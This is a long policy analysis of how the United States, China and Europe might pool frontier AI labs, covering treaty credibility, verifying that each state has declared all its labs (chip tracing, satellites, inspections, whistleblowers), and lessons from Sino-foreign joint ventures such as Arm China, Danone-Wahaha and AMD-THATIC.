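A committee of China's National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and in practice it approves what the leadership sends it, so Chinese leaders don't face the risk that 34 senators can block a treaty, as they can in the United States. But officials, companies and engineers can still weaken a deal when they carry it out.

A joint lab would need separate decisions from the planning agency that reviews foreign investment, the internet regulator and the commerce ministry. Each could add conditions or delay its decision. Zhipu's city investors could hold out for compensation, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, could do as little as possible for the joint lab.

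Beijing could also promise a contribution that its labs are technically unable to make. Political authority could not fix the problems that DeepSeek had when officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips.

Nationalist opinion could also limit what Beijing accepts. The Communist Party claims credit for ending a century in which foreign powers forced unequal treaties on China, and critics could call a lab in which China had 30% of the votes another such treaty. In May 2019, late in trade negotiations, American officials accused China of deleting commitments from the draft agreement. China's chief negotiator, Liu He, answered that the text had to be balanced because every country has its dignity. Outsiders could not tell whether Xi Jinping had changed his mind about the commitments or other leaders had rejected them.

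Beijing has trouble using domestic opposition as a bargaining tool. Putnam, following Schelling, observes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that such opposition prevents them from accepting a bad deal. If Beijing said that the Chinese public would not accept less than 40% of the votes, the White House might answer that Beijing can shape public opinion through the newspapers it controls.

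Street protests can make the claim more believable. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that when Chinese leaders allow anti-foreign protests, they risk the crowds turning on the government if it backs down. Beijing allowed protests in 1999, after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade. It prevented them in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, and Weiss reads this as a sign that it wanted a settlement.

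### Promises that are easy to make

If Xi could order DeepSeek into a joint lab, he could also order it out. No Chinese court would stop him, and no opposition party would use the decision against him in an election. Beijing could therefore promise a lab more easily than Washington could, but its partners would find the promise harder to believe.

The US-China trade deal of January 2020 gives some support to this view. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The deal took effect within a month, and neither country's legislature voted on it. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that China had bought less than 60% of the total it had promised, and none of the extra $200 billion. But the pandemic began weeks after the signing, and Boeing could not deliver many of the aircraft that China might have bought, so it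 is hard to know how much of the shortfall was deliberate.

American promises are not reliably better. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which President Obama had made without asking the Senate to ratify it. A president could join China in a shared AI lab in the same way, and a successor could leave it just as quickly.

An American promise becomes more credible as more parties consent to it. If the Senate has approved the treaty, Congress has paid for the shares and the founders have signed the merger, a later president would struggle to undo all three. But needing those consents also makes the deal hard to reach. If the White House avoided them to get a quick agreement, its promise would be as easy to reverse as Beijing's, and it would have less power than Beijing to make its lab take part. Beijing might reasonably prefer a modest commitment that Congress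 had voted for to a larger one that only the president had signed.

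## Checking that a state has contributed all its labs

If both governments won the consent they need at home and announced that they had contributed all their frontier labs, each would want evidence that the other was telling the truth. Each announcement contains four claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other three were true.

| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The list is complete | A lab that nobody declared |
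| The named lab has moved | The old owner keeps the best researchers, the chips or the final say |
| There is no successor | Former staff, or the state, build a new lab afterwards |
| Nobody outside gives orders | The old owner or a government still instructs the lab's people |

Inspectors can directly observe only the lab's move. The rest of the pledge is that the state has no other such lab, which is much harder to prove. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that a state can give a credible account of what a known team does but can hardly show that no other team exists. They rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today. But a project meant to be the only one at the frontier also needs a ban on rivals, and they expect that reliable checks on data centres would take a few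 years of serious work.

After the move, the joint lab can run the weights it receives, count the chips, put the researchers on its payroll and read the contracts that set out who decides what, but it still cannot show that the old owner kept no copy of the weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy is of little use without chips, so the partners would care a great deal about where the chips went.

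### What the public records show

| Claim | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list | Securities filings and the press cover the big companies, but not classified work | Company registers and model filings cover commercial labs, but not models kept in-house | Published budgets cover civilian public labs, but not all defence work |
| Lab has moved | Merger filings and court records | Changes in the shareholder register | Audited accounts of money and computing time |
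| No successor | Fundraising notices, job moves, trade-secret lawsuits | New company registrations, possibly under other people's names | Grant and subsidy records |
| No outside orders | Lawsuits, leaks, congressional inquiries | Very little | Board minutes, auditors, parliamentary questions |

American ownership records are excellent for listed companies and poor for the rest. Anyone who buys more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it within days. Delaware does not ask unlisted companies who their shareholders are, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new federal register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from or control a company. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a public register about DeepSeek's shareholders than about OpenAI's. American courts partly make up for this. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI,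 for example, put years of the founders' emails on the public record. But securities law lets the head of a national security agency, acting on the president's authority, excuse a company from keeping accurate books on a secret matter.

In China, the person on the register may be a nominee who holds the shares for somebody else. Chinese courts generally enforce these private arrangements between the two parties. Since November 2024, companies have had to report their beneficial owners to the authorities, but the public cannot search these records. A company that lists in Hong Kong must name its controlling shareholders and early investors in its prospectus. Zhipu and MiniMax have both published one. Even then, a Chinese company needs official approval before it gives foreign auditors or bankers anything that contains state secrets, and officials interpret that term broadly. Private investigators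 also risk detention. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that checks companies' backgrounds, and detained its five Chinese employees.

European public money is the easiest to follow. The EU publishes the names of its grant recipients, and its auditors examine the accounts of every Joint Undertaking each year. Private European owners have become harder to trace since November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to the public.

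### Owners leave more traces than orders

An owner normally wants to be able to collect profits, sell the shares and go to court if cheated. That takes contracts, bank transfers and registered names, even when a nominee holds the shares. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, mapped the corporate ownership behind a chip importer that had $4.6 billion of business and was already under American scrutiny.

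Governments have sometimes hidden their ownership of a company for decades. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and held it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The Germans left in the 1990s and the Americans in 2018. Journalists published the full story only in 2020, after they obtained an internal CIA history. Even so, the arrangement left written records, because somebody had to document the purchase and share out the profits.

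A government can give a lab orders by phone, so even a complete recording of the lab's board meetings would miss a call to a director the night before. Harack and colleagues make this point about staff. A government can hand over extensive records of how it manages its researchers and still influence them through loyalty tests and threats. They consider this problem extremely difficult because states have so many ways to influence people and usually cannot give them up.

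Obedience can also look like free choice. If DeepSeek's founder votes against an American proposal, he may have taken instructions, guessed what Beijing wanted or disagreed with the proposal himself. To tell which, an inspector would have to know how he would have voted if Beijing had no power over him. The same problem arises when an American executive delays a model after a call from the White House, though an American who resents the call is freer to tell a reporter.

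### Chemical plants and American warrants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to private industry worldwide. Each government must declare every plant in its territory, whoever owns it, that handles more than a set quantity of certain chemicals. For example, a plant must be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics. American companies report to the Commerce Department, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation's inspectors can visit the larger plants, take samples and interview staff. Before the pandemic they carried out 241 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible plants.

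The duty to declare depends on the chemical, so a state-owned plant in China and a listed company's plant in Texas fill in the same kind of form. An AI treaty could likewise require a declaration for every site with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Governments would then not have to agree on what counts as a "lab" or who really owns one.

Any member can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the host has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no government has ever used this power. If one did, the host could still protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers. That may be tolerable in a chemical plant, where the inspector can still look at the pipes and take a sample, but in an AI lab it would hide almost everything.

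American law makes challenge inspections harder still. Under a 1998 act, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant. A judge can issue an administrative warrant for a routine visit if the government chose the plant by a neutral procedure, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, with sworn evidence of probable cause. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception.

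Suppose Beijing suspects, from a spy's report, that a warehouse in Ohio contains an undeclared lab. To get inspectors inside against the owner's wishes, American prosecutors would have to put the evidence before a judge, and Beijing would have to reveal enough of it to satisfy the court. Beijing might forgo the inspection to avoid exposing the spy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mixed record of getting complete lists from its members. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under international supervision. Inspectors then spent more than a decade finding gaps in its declaration.

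### Wider nuclear declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar failure in Iraq. Its inspectors regularly visited the declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors discovered how much they had missed.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widens what a country must declare. The country must describe every building on a nuclear site, name the makers of key equipment such as centrifuge parts, report certain exports and set out its plans for the next ten years. It must also report nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material. This duty is strict if the state funds or controls the research, but if a private body does sensitive work on its own, such as uranium enrichment, the government must make "every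 reasonable effort" to find out and report it. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.

A pooling agreement could use the rule for private research almost unchanged. The US government would promise to look for private frontier labs and report any it found. It would not have to guarantee that there were no others, which it probably could not honestly do.

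Nuclear inspectors can use a cotton swab to pick up uranium particles years after the material was handled, but a finished training run leaves no trace in the building for AI inspectors to find. Even with swabs, the IAEA's strongest conclusion after years of work in a country is that it has found "no indication" of undeclared nuclear material.

The United States and China have not accepted the full rules, and as recognised nuclear powers they did not have to. The American version of the protocol lets Washington exclude anything with direct national security significance, and the Chinese version mainly covers China's dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

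Tips from governments have mattered as much as inspectors' visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that intelligence from member states led the IAEA to demand a special inspection in North Korea over undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused in 1993 and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

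### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. About two years later it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did make medicines, but its main purpose was to develop plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons for the armed forces. Its deputy head, Ken Alibek, later wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites.

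The convention gave other governments no way to inspect any of this, and it still has no formal system of verification. Harack and colleagues explain that offensive and defensive biology are hard to tell apart, so inspections could not have been effective without exposing the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology. Inspections of frontier AI would have the same difficulty.

American intelligence had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme since 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. It learned how large Biopreparat was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up and had a civilian explanation for nearly everything, including a chamber built to withstand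 explosions. But at the Vector institute in Siberia, a junior employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff worked with smallpox, which the institute was not supposed to have. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

Ownership records would not have helped, because the state openly owned Biopreparat and lied about its purpose. The United States, for its part, has used private companies as cover. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship that was said to belong to the businessman Howard Hughes and to be looking for minerals on the seabed.

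Biopreparat stayed hidden for about 15 years despite its thousands of employees. But the Soviet Union rarely let its scientists travel, and Biopreparat's first senior defector left during a trip abroad. Beijing's travel limits on AI researchers would therefore worry an inspector, even if they were imposed only to stop foreign companies from recruiting the researchers.

### What would give away a hidden lab

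*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could find an undeclared AI project. It describes six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The devices mainly reveal misuse of data centres that inspectors already know about. To find unknown sites, governments would depend more on chip records, satellites and people.

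| Method | What it could reveal | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips to their owners | Chips missing from the declarations | Works now for most chips; a full register needs the chipmakers' and governments' help |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Usable now; unreliable for smaller sites |
| Power meters inside declared sites | Undeclared work at a known site | In research; one to two years away on an optimistic estimate |
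| Following researchers' jobs | A team that has dropped out of sight | Usable now by intelligence agencies; no agreed procedure |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Usable now; weak if the state coaches or threatens staff |
| Whistleblower programmes | Direct testimony | Could start quickly; weak in secret projects |

Chips are easier to count than researchers or ideas because few companies can make them. Belfield found that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59. Inspectors could set an upper limit on the number of chips a hidden lab could own by subtracting the chips in declared data centres from all those that factories have produced.

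In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to account for the world's frontier AI chips using public data. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million chips to a company, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unexplained. That is a loose limit, since a million chips would be enough for about five sites the size of xAI's in Memphis in 2025.

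Governments could do better with access to the chipmakers' customer records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. If that rate held for the 20.2 million, about 300,000 would still be missing. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

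The count is least reliable in China, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smuggled chips amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Chinese sellers use shell companies abroad and label shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. American officials have hidden location trackers in some shipments, but only those already under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, which cites two people with direct knowledge. A pledge from Beijing would therefore have to include chips that China was officially not allowed to receive.

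Inspectors could also count the wrong machines. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites a case in which smugglers learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and put the numbers on other equipment. An inspector who checked only serial numbers would have found nothing missing.

### Heat, electricity and small sites

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

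Estimates of a known site's size are rough too. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from the number and diameter of the fans on the roof, but the true capacity could be twice or half its estimate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

These thresholds apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government disguised the building, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may well detect more.

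A government might instead hide work inside a data centre it has declared. Suppose a 10-megawatt site needs 9 megawatts for the training run its operator reported. The other megawatt could run about 1,000 chips on something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a formula for the most hidden computation that a given power reading allows. The method requires a meter that the operator cannot tamper with, so it does not cover buildings without one. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that where such equipment is not ready, inspectors can often rely on more physical access instead.

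A small hidden site could matter even if frontier models need enormous data centres. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden team would eventually need more chips. Until then it could be almost impossible to detect, and it could take what it learned to a bigger site.

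### People who know

Frontier labs need a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists leave out most of the builders, electricians and suppliers, who might also notice something odd. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI, so observers could notice if a few hundred of them disappeared from conferences and job sites.

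In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Silence is weaker evidence of a hidden AI lab, because companies already keep their best methods secret. Inspectors could also monitor where researchers work, but only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include this. As AI takes over more of the research, a hidden lab will need fewer people, so it will be harder to find this way.

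Interviews and whistleblowing depend on whether people who know about a violation feel safe talking. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which selected employees regularly travel to a neutral place, where each can privately report a violation and ask for asylum with their family. The state could still hide the violation from those employees, choose loyal ones or threaten their relatives. Harack and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowing to help in open settings such as universities, but not with armed forces or secret government projects.

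Biopreparat is a partial counterexample. A defector exposed its secret military programme, but only after 15 years, and an AI pool might need an answer within months.

Money and legal protection could encourage people to report hidden labs. Scher's model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft superintelligence treaty would also offer informants asylum, because the nuclear treaties do not protect them from their own governments. Without an exemption in national law, an American or Chinese citizen who told the other country's inspectors about a classified lab would be committing a crime.

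### Three invented pledges

Suppose Washington contributes two listed companies, Alder and Birch, and declares that no other American lab works at the frontier. Chinese analysts check this declaration against securities filings, cloud contracts and satellite images, and find no other large commercial site. A classified project could still exist, but one big enough to compete would need power lines and cooling that satellites can see. The merger filings list what the two companies owned, and inspectors count the chips. Of Alder's 1,000 researchers, 950 join the pool.

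Six months later, 30 of the other 50 start a company in California, where the law voids most agreements not to compete with a former employer. The company files a short fundraising notice that names its directors but not its investors or its research plans. It rents 8,000 chips, about 2,000 from each of four cloud providers. That is enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 15 days. The founders say they are designing drugs. Washington may believe them, and Beijing has no evidence that would persuade a judge to issue a warrant. The claim that Alder has no successor therefore remains unverifiable.

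Beijing contributes Heron, a founder-run lab in Hangzhou with 30,000 chips. The register shows the transfer of the founder's shares, and the serial numbers on the chips match the sellers' records. The Americans are less sure that Beijing has contributed all its labs, because smuggled chips could supply a second one. They can reduce this doubt over time with satellites, customs records and informants.

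Then Heron's former engineers all oppose moving the next training run to the pool's American site. They argue, reasonably, that the site is insecure, but an official may have called them the night before and told them what to say. Interviewers question each engineer separately and get the same answer, as they would whether the engineers were honest or coached. Their families live in China, so a promise of asylum for the engineers alone would not free them to speak. Even with more inspectors in Hangzhou, the Americans could not verify that nobody outside the pool is giving the engineers orders.

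The EU and seven governments contribute Meridian, a non-profit lab, and the use of 12,000 chips. Running all year, those chips should provide about 105 million chip-hours, but the accounts show 96 million. The operators logged the difference as maintenance, and an auditor can check their logs against the electricity bills. If a successor to Meridian were publicly funded, it would probably appear in published grants and subsidies.

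But the pledge also includes a claim that Europe has no other advanced lab, and the EU cannot vouch for its members' military projects. In 2024 the French defence ministry ordered a classified supercomputer for military AI. EU officials have no right to inspect it, so France would have to make that part of the pledge itself and decide what foreigners may see. Washington and Beijing might not pursue the matter as long as the French machine remained far too small to train a frontier model.

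## What Sino-foreign joint ventures show

Foreign companies have shared designs, factories and profits with Chinese partners, many of them state-owned, for more than 40 years. They usually did so through a joint venture, a new company that the partners own together. Car makers often split their ventures 50-50, so in many cases a publicly traded company and a state-owned one held equal shares. But the foreign company contributed technology, while the Chinese partner contributed permission to sell in China.

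### Trading technology for a market

A General Motors delegation introduced Chinese officials to the idea of joint ventures in 1978, according to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024). China began to admit foreign investors the next year. American Motors set up the first car venture in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai in 1984. These early ventures let foreign car makers avoid a tariff of around 250% on imported cars. The car makers mostly shipped in kits of parts for Chinese workers to assemble, so their Chinese partners learned little.

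In 1994 the State Council banned the kits, required foreign car makers to open research centres and use local parts, and capped their share of a venture at 50%. The Chinese partner was always a state-owned company, which let officials supervise the venture's main decisions. A foreign company could have at most two ventures, according to the Hinrich Foundation (2025), which studies trade.

Economists call this exchange "quid pro quo", and it applied to many industries besides cars. In 1995 the government published a catalogue that classed industries as encouraged, neutral, restricted or prohibited. Foreigners usually needed a Chinese partner to enter the restricted industries, which included some chemicals, medicines and electronics. Bai and colleagues count 38 industries with a 50% cap on foreign ownership.

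When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, it agreed to stop demanding technology in return for market access and dropped the requirement for a local partner in many industries. Foreign companies then increasingly chose to own their Chinese businesses outright. Official figures in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) show that joint ventures fell from 63% of foreign investment in 1997 to 22% in 2012. Some officials kept asking for technology informally. In a 2018 survey of 434 companies by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 21% reported such pressure, as did 44% of those in aerospace.

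In 2018 China began letting foreign electric-car makers fully own their factories there, which allowed Tesla to build in Shanghai without a Chinese partner. It removed the cap on foreign ownership for all car makers in 2022.

Beijing could get tough terms from foreign companies only where they wanted Chinese customers. Minnich (2022), in *Re-Innovation Nation*, argues that Beijing's leverage was weakest in industries that mostly processed imports for re-export, even when it considered the technology strategic.

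### How much the Chinese partners learned

The largest estimate comes from *Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015). The paper builds a mathematical model of the world economy around "technology capital", the designs and inventions that a company can use in many countries at once, such as the plans for a new car. When China demands a share of the plans, it is in effect collecting a tax in the form of technology.

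Nobody can observe how much technology foreign companies handed over, so the economists used a model to infer it from how much those companies invested in China. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015) reports their estimate that by 2010 more than half of Chinese firms' technology had come from foreign firms. They also estimated that advanced countries had about 5% less knowledge than they would have had without the policy, because companies that expected to give away part of their work did less of it. Both figures depend on how well the model explains companies' investment decisions.

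The economists had firmer evidence about the limits of these deals, from inventions that a Chinese firm and a foreign partner had patented jointly in China. In virtually every case, the foreign partner either had no matching patent abroad or had left the Chinese firm's name off it. Likewise, the state-owned car maker SAIC shared the right to build General Motors' cars in China but could not sell those models in the United States. Prescott argues that this limit made the deals worth accepting for the foreign partners.

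Jiang and colleagues measured how companies changed after joining a venture. They matched a government list of joint ventures with data on Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, and compared about 18,000 companies that had foreign partners with about 116,000 that did not. Foreign investors had picked companies that were already larger and more productive, so the researchers also compared each company with its own earlier record. After a company entered a joint venture, its productivity rose by an extra 7.3% and its patent applications by about 5%. The productivity gain was 15% when estimated with a second statistical method. With an American partner, the gain was about 13%.

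Joint ventures also made other Chinese firms in the same industry more productive. For each extra percentage point of an industry's sales that joint ventures made, these firms became about 0.9% more productive before China joined the WTO and 1.5% more productive afterwards. Jiang and colleagues think the effect grew because WTO rules gave foreign companies more protection, which made them willing to bring better technology. If they are right, China learned more from foreign companies after it reduced its demands on them.

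Shared ownership may not have been necessary for Chinese firms to benefit from foreign companies. *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019), a summary of an earlier version of the study, estimates that wholly foreign-owned companies helped other Chinese firms about as much as joint ventures did. Each group accounted for around 10% of Chinese firms' productivity growth.

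### Engines, seats and defects

Bai and colleagues studied only car makers, but in much more detail. They used surveys from 2001 to 2014 in which owners rated nearly every car model made in China on 19 aspects of quality, from the engine to the seats.

The test relies on foreign car makers having different strengths. BMW's venture with the Chinese company Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) makes fuel-efficient ones. If the Chinese partners were learning from these ventures, Brilliance's own-brand cars should have had unusually good engines, and FAW's should have been unusually fuel-efficient.

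The Chinese partners' cars did resemble their foreign partners' cars in this way, but only slightly. About a tenth of a venture's advantage in any aspect of quality showed up in its Chinese partner's own models of the same class. The researchers then calculated what this meant for defects per 100 cars:

| Step | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|
| Chinese partners' own models in 2001 | 498 |
| Joint ventures' models, average for 2001 to 2014 | 179 |
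| Gap | 319 |
| Part of the gap that the partnership closed (9.8%) | 31 |
| Chinese partners' total improvement by 2014 | 375 |

The partnerships therefore account for 31 of the 375 defects, or 8.3% of the improvement. The other 344 disappeared for reasons that could also have helped car makers without a foreign partner, such as better suppliers across the industry.

What the partners did learn seems to have come mainly through people. Using LinkedIn profiles, Bai and colleagues estimated that workers who changed jobs accounted for 34% of the effect, and shared suppliers for another 14%. They do not claim that either caused the learning. Formal technology sales hardly mattered, since only 27 of the industry's 10,626 patent transfers and licences came from a joint venture. The learning was also slow. It was clearest in partnerships more than ten years old, and the researchers found none in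 ventures formed after 2000.

### Why one study found that the policy backfired

Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, came to a much more negative conclusion about joint ventures in *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption* (2018). She examined how car makers responded when China announced tougher fuel-economy standards in 2009. A company could meet them by adopting better engine technology or by making its cars smaller and less powerful. Chinese companies tended to make cheaper, less powerful cars, and the companies with foreign partners lowered the quality of their cars more than the others did.

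A likely reason is that a joint venture gives the Chinese partner income that selling its own cars could reduce. Suppose a venture earns 10,000 yuan per car and the partner receives half. The partner could launch its own model and earn 8,000 yuan per car. But if every buyer would otherwise have bought the venture's car, the partner would lose 5,000 yuan of venture income on each sale, for a net gain of only 3,000. A rival with no foreign partner would gain the full 8,000, so it has much more reason to invest in a good car.

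Howell's findings and those of Bai and colleagues can both be right, because a company can learn from its partner and still have little reason to use what it learns. Bai and colleagues tested whether the Chinese companies' cars had the same strengths as their partners' cars, while Howell tested what those companies did when they needed better technology.

Howell's result seems to conflict more directly with the 7.3% gain that Jiang and colleagues found, but most of the companies in Jiang and colleagues' data were private, while the car makers with foreign partners were all state-owned. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the gain shrank as the state's stake in the Chinese company rose, from about 10% with no state ownership to zero at a stake of roughly 42%. They also estimated that a wholly state-owned partner would have become less productive, although this estimate is imprecise.

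The "more than half" from Holmes and colleagues is far higher than the 8.3% from Bai and colleagues because the two figures measure different things. Holmes and colleagues count designs that a Chinese company owns jointly and uses inside the venture. Bai and colleagues count only what improved the Chinese company's own cars, beyond what every other car maker in China learned from the foreigners. Joint ownership doesn't guarantee that kind of improvement, so a state-owned company could have co-owned the plans for a Buick for 20 years and still been unable to design a car as good.

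China's later success with electric cars gives Howell some support. BYD and Geely had no joint venture of this kind in the period Bai and colleagues studied, and both became bigger electric-car makers than FAW. *Industrial Policy Without Illusions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the state-owned joint ventures among the failures that came before the electric-car boom.

### The cost to other American companies

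An American company could profit from a joint venture while strengthening the competitors of every other American company in its industry. As Choi and Shin (2025) explain in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?*, the company had no reason to count the other companies' losses, so American companies may have formed more ventures than was good for the United States.

In a model of the American and Chinese economies, Americans would have been 1.2% better off in the long run if the United States had stopped all joint ventures between American and Chinese firms in 1999. Stopping them in 2025 would leave Americans 0.7% worse off, because Chinese firms had nearly caught up and had less left to learn. The model covers trade and innovation but not military power, so we can infer little about AI labs from these percentages. In a third version, American companies had to compensate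 other American firms for the harm their ventures caused. Companies then formed fewer ventures, and the ones that remained benefited the United States.

### Arm China and the company seal

In three well-known ventures, a share of ownership did not come with a matching share of control, although the studies treat it as if it does. Two of the ventures ended in disputes between the partners, and the US government cut the third off from its American supplier. Thousands of other ventures have operated without such trouble. Foreign investors set up more than 6,000 in 2015 alone.

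In June 2018, Arm, a British company that designs the processors in most mobile phones, sold 51% of its Chinese subsidiary for $775 million to a group of mainly Chinese investors, some of them state-backed. Arm kept 49%, and Arm China received the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers.

In June 2020 Arm China's board voted seven to one to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over outside investments that it considered a conflict of interest. Arm and the largest Chinese investor, the private equity firm Hopu, both wanted him to leave. Wu stayed in office because he held the company's seal, the official stamp that Chinese companies use to sign contracts, instruct banks and file papers with the authorities. He was also the registered legal representative, the one person whom officials and courts treat as speaking for the company. To replace him, the board had to file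 documents stamped with the seal he held.

Wu ran Arm China for almost two more years, against the wishes of its main shareholders on both sides, until the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative in April 2022 and the company could issue a new seal. By then Arm had moved its shares into a company controlled by SoftBank, its Japanese owner, and kept an indirect stake of about 5%. When Arm went public in 2023, it warned investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China, which supplied about a quarter of Arm's revenue.

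### Danone and the parallel companies

In 1996 the French food company Danone and a Hong Kong investment bank took 51% of a group of ventures with Wahaha, a Hangzhou drinks company that belonged to a district government. Danone later bought the bank's stake, which gave it a majority of the shares and board seats. But it left management to Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, and the business grew into one of China's largest drinks makers.

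Meanwhile, Zong and his associates built dozens of companies outside the ventures. These parallel companies made and sold similar drinks under the Wahaha brand through the same distributors, but Danone received none of their profits. In 2007 Danone publicly accused Zong of breaking their contracts and demanded 51% of the parallel companies too. Lawsuits followed in several countries.

Zong resigned as chairman, but Wahaha's staff and distributors supported him and rejected the Danone executive who took his place. Wahaha had agreed to transfer its trademark to the venture, but the Chinese trademark office had never approved the transfer. In December 2007, arbitrators in Hangzhou ruled that the trademark still belonged to Wahaha. Danone gave up in September 2009 and sold its 51% stake to its Chinese partners, reportedly for about €300 million.

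A joint AI lab could have the same problem if one partner used the lab's methods and staff to build a second one. Danone had a board majority and a right to see the ventures' accounts, but still could not stop the partner that ran the business every day.

### AMD's licence and the American export list

The chipmaker AMD set up its Chinese partnership more cautiously. In 2016 it agreed to license its server processor designs to two joint ventures with THATIC, an investment company partly owned by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD would receive $293 million and later royalties.

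| Venture | AMD's share | THATIC's share | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiguang Microelectronics | 51% | 49% | Hold the licence and have the chips made |
| Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design | 30% | 70% | Adapt the designs and sell the chips |

AMD had a majority stake in the company that held its technology, while THATIC controlled the one that dealt with customers. AMD also decided which designs to hand over and licensed only one generation.

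US export controls, not a dispute between the partners, ended AMD's technical help. In June 2019 the Commerce Department put THATIC and both ventures on its Entity List, saying the technology could serve Chinese military supercomputers. AMD then needed a government licence to supply them, and its 51% stake did not exempt it. The Chinese side kept the designs it already had and went on developing chips from them. THATIC, renamed Hygon, listed in Shanghai in August 2022.

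American pressure can end a joint venture even without a government order. Jiang and colleagues recount that Symantec, an American security software company, left its venture with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2012, largely because it feared the connection would harm its standing with the US government.

### TikTok in reverse

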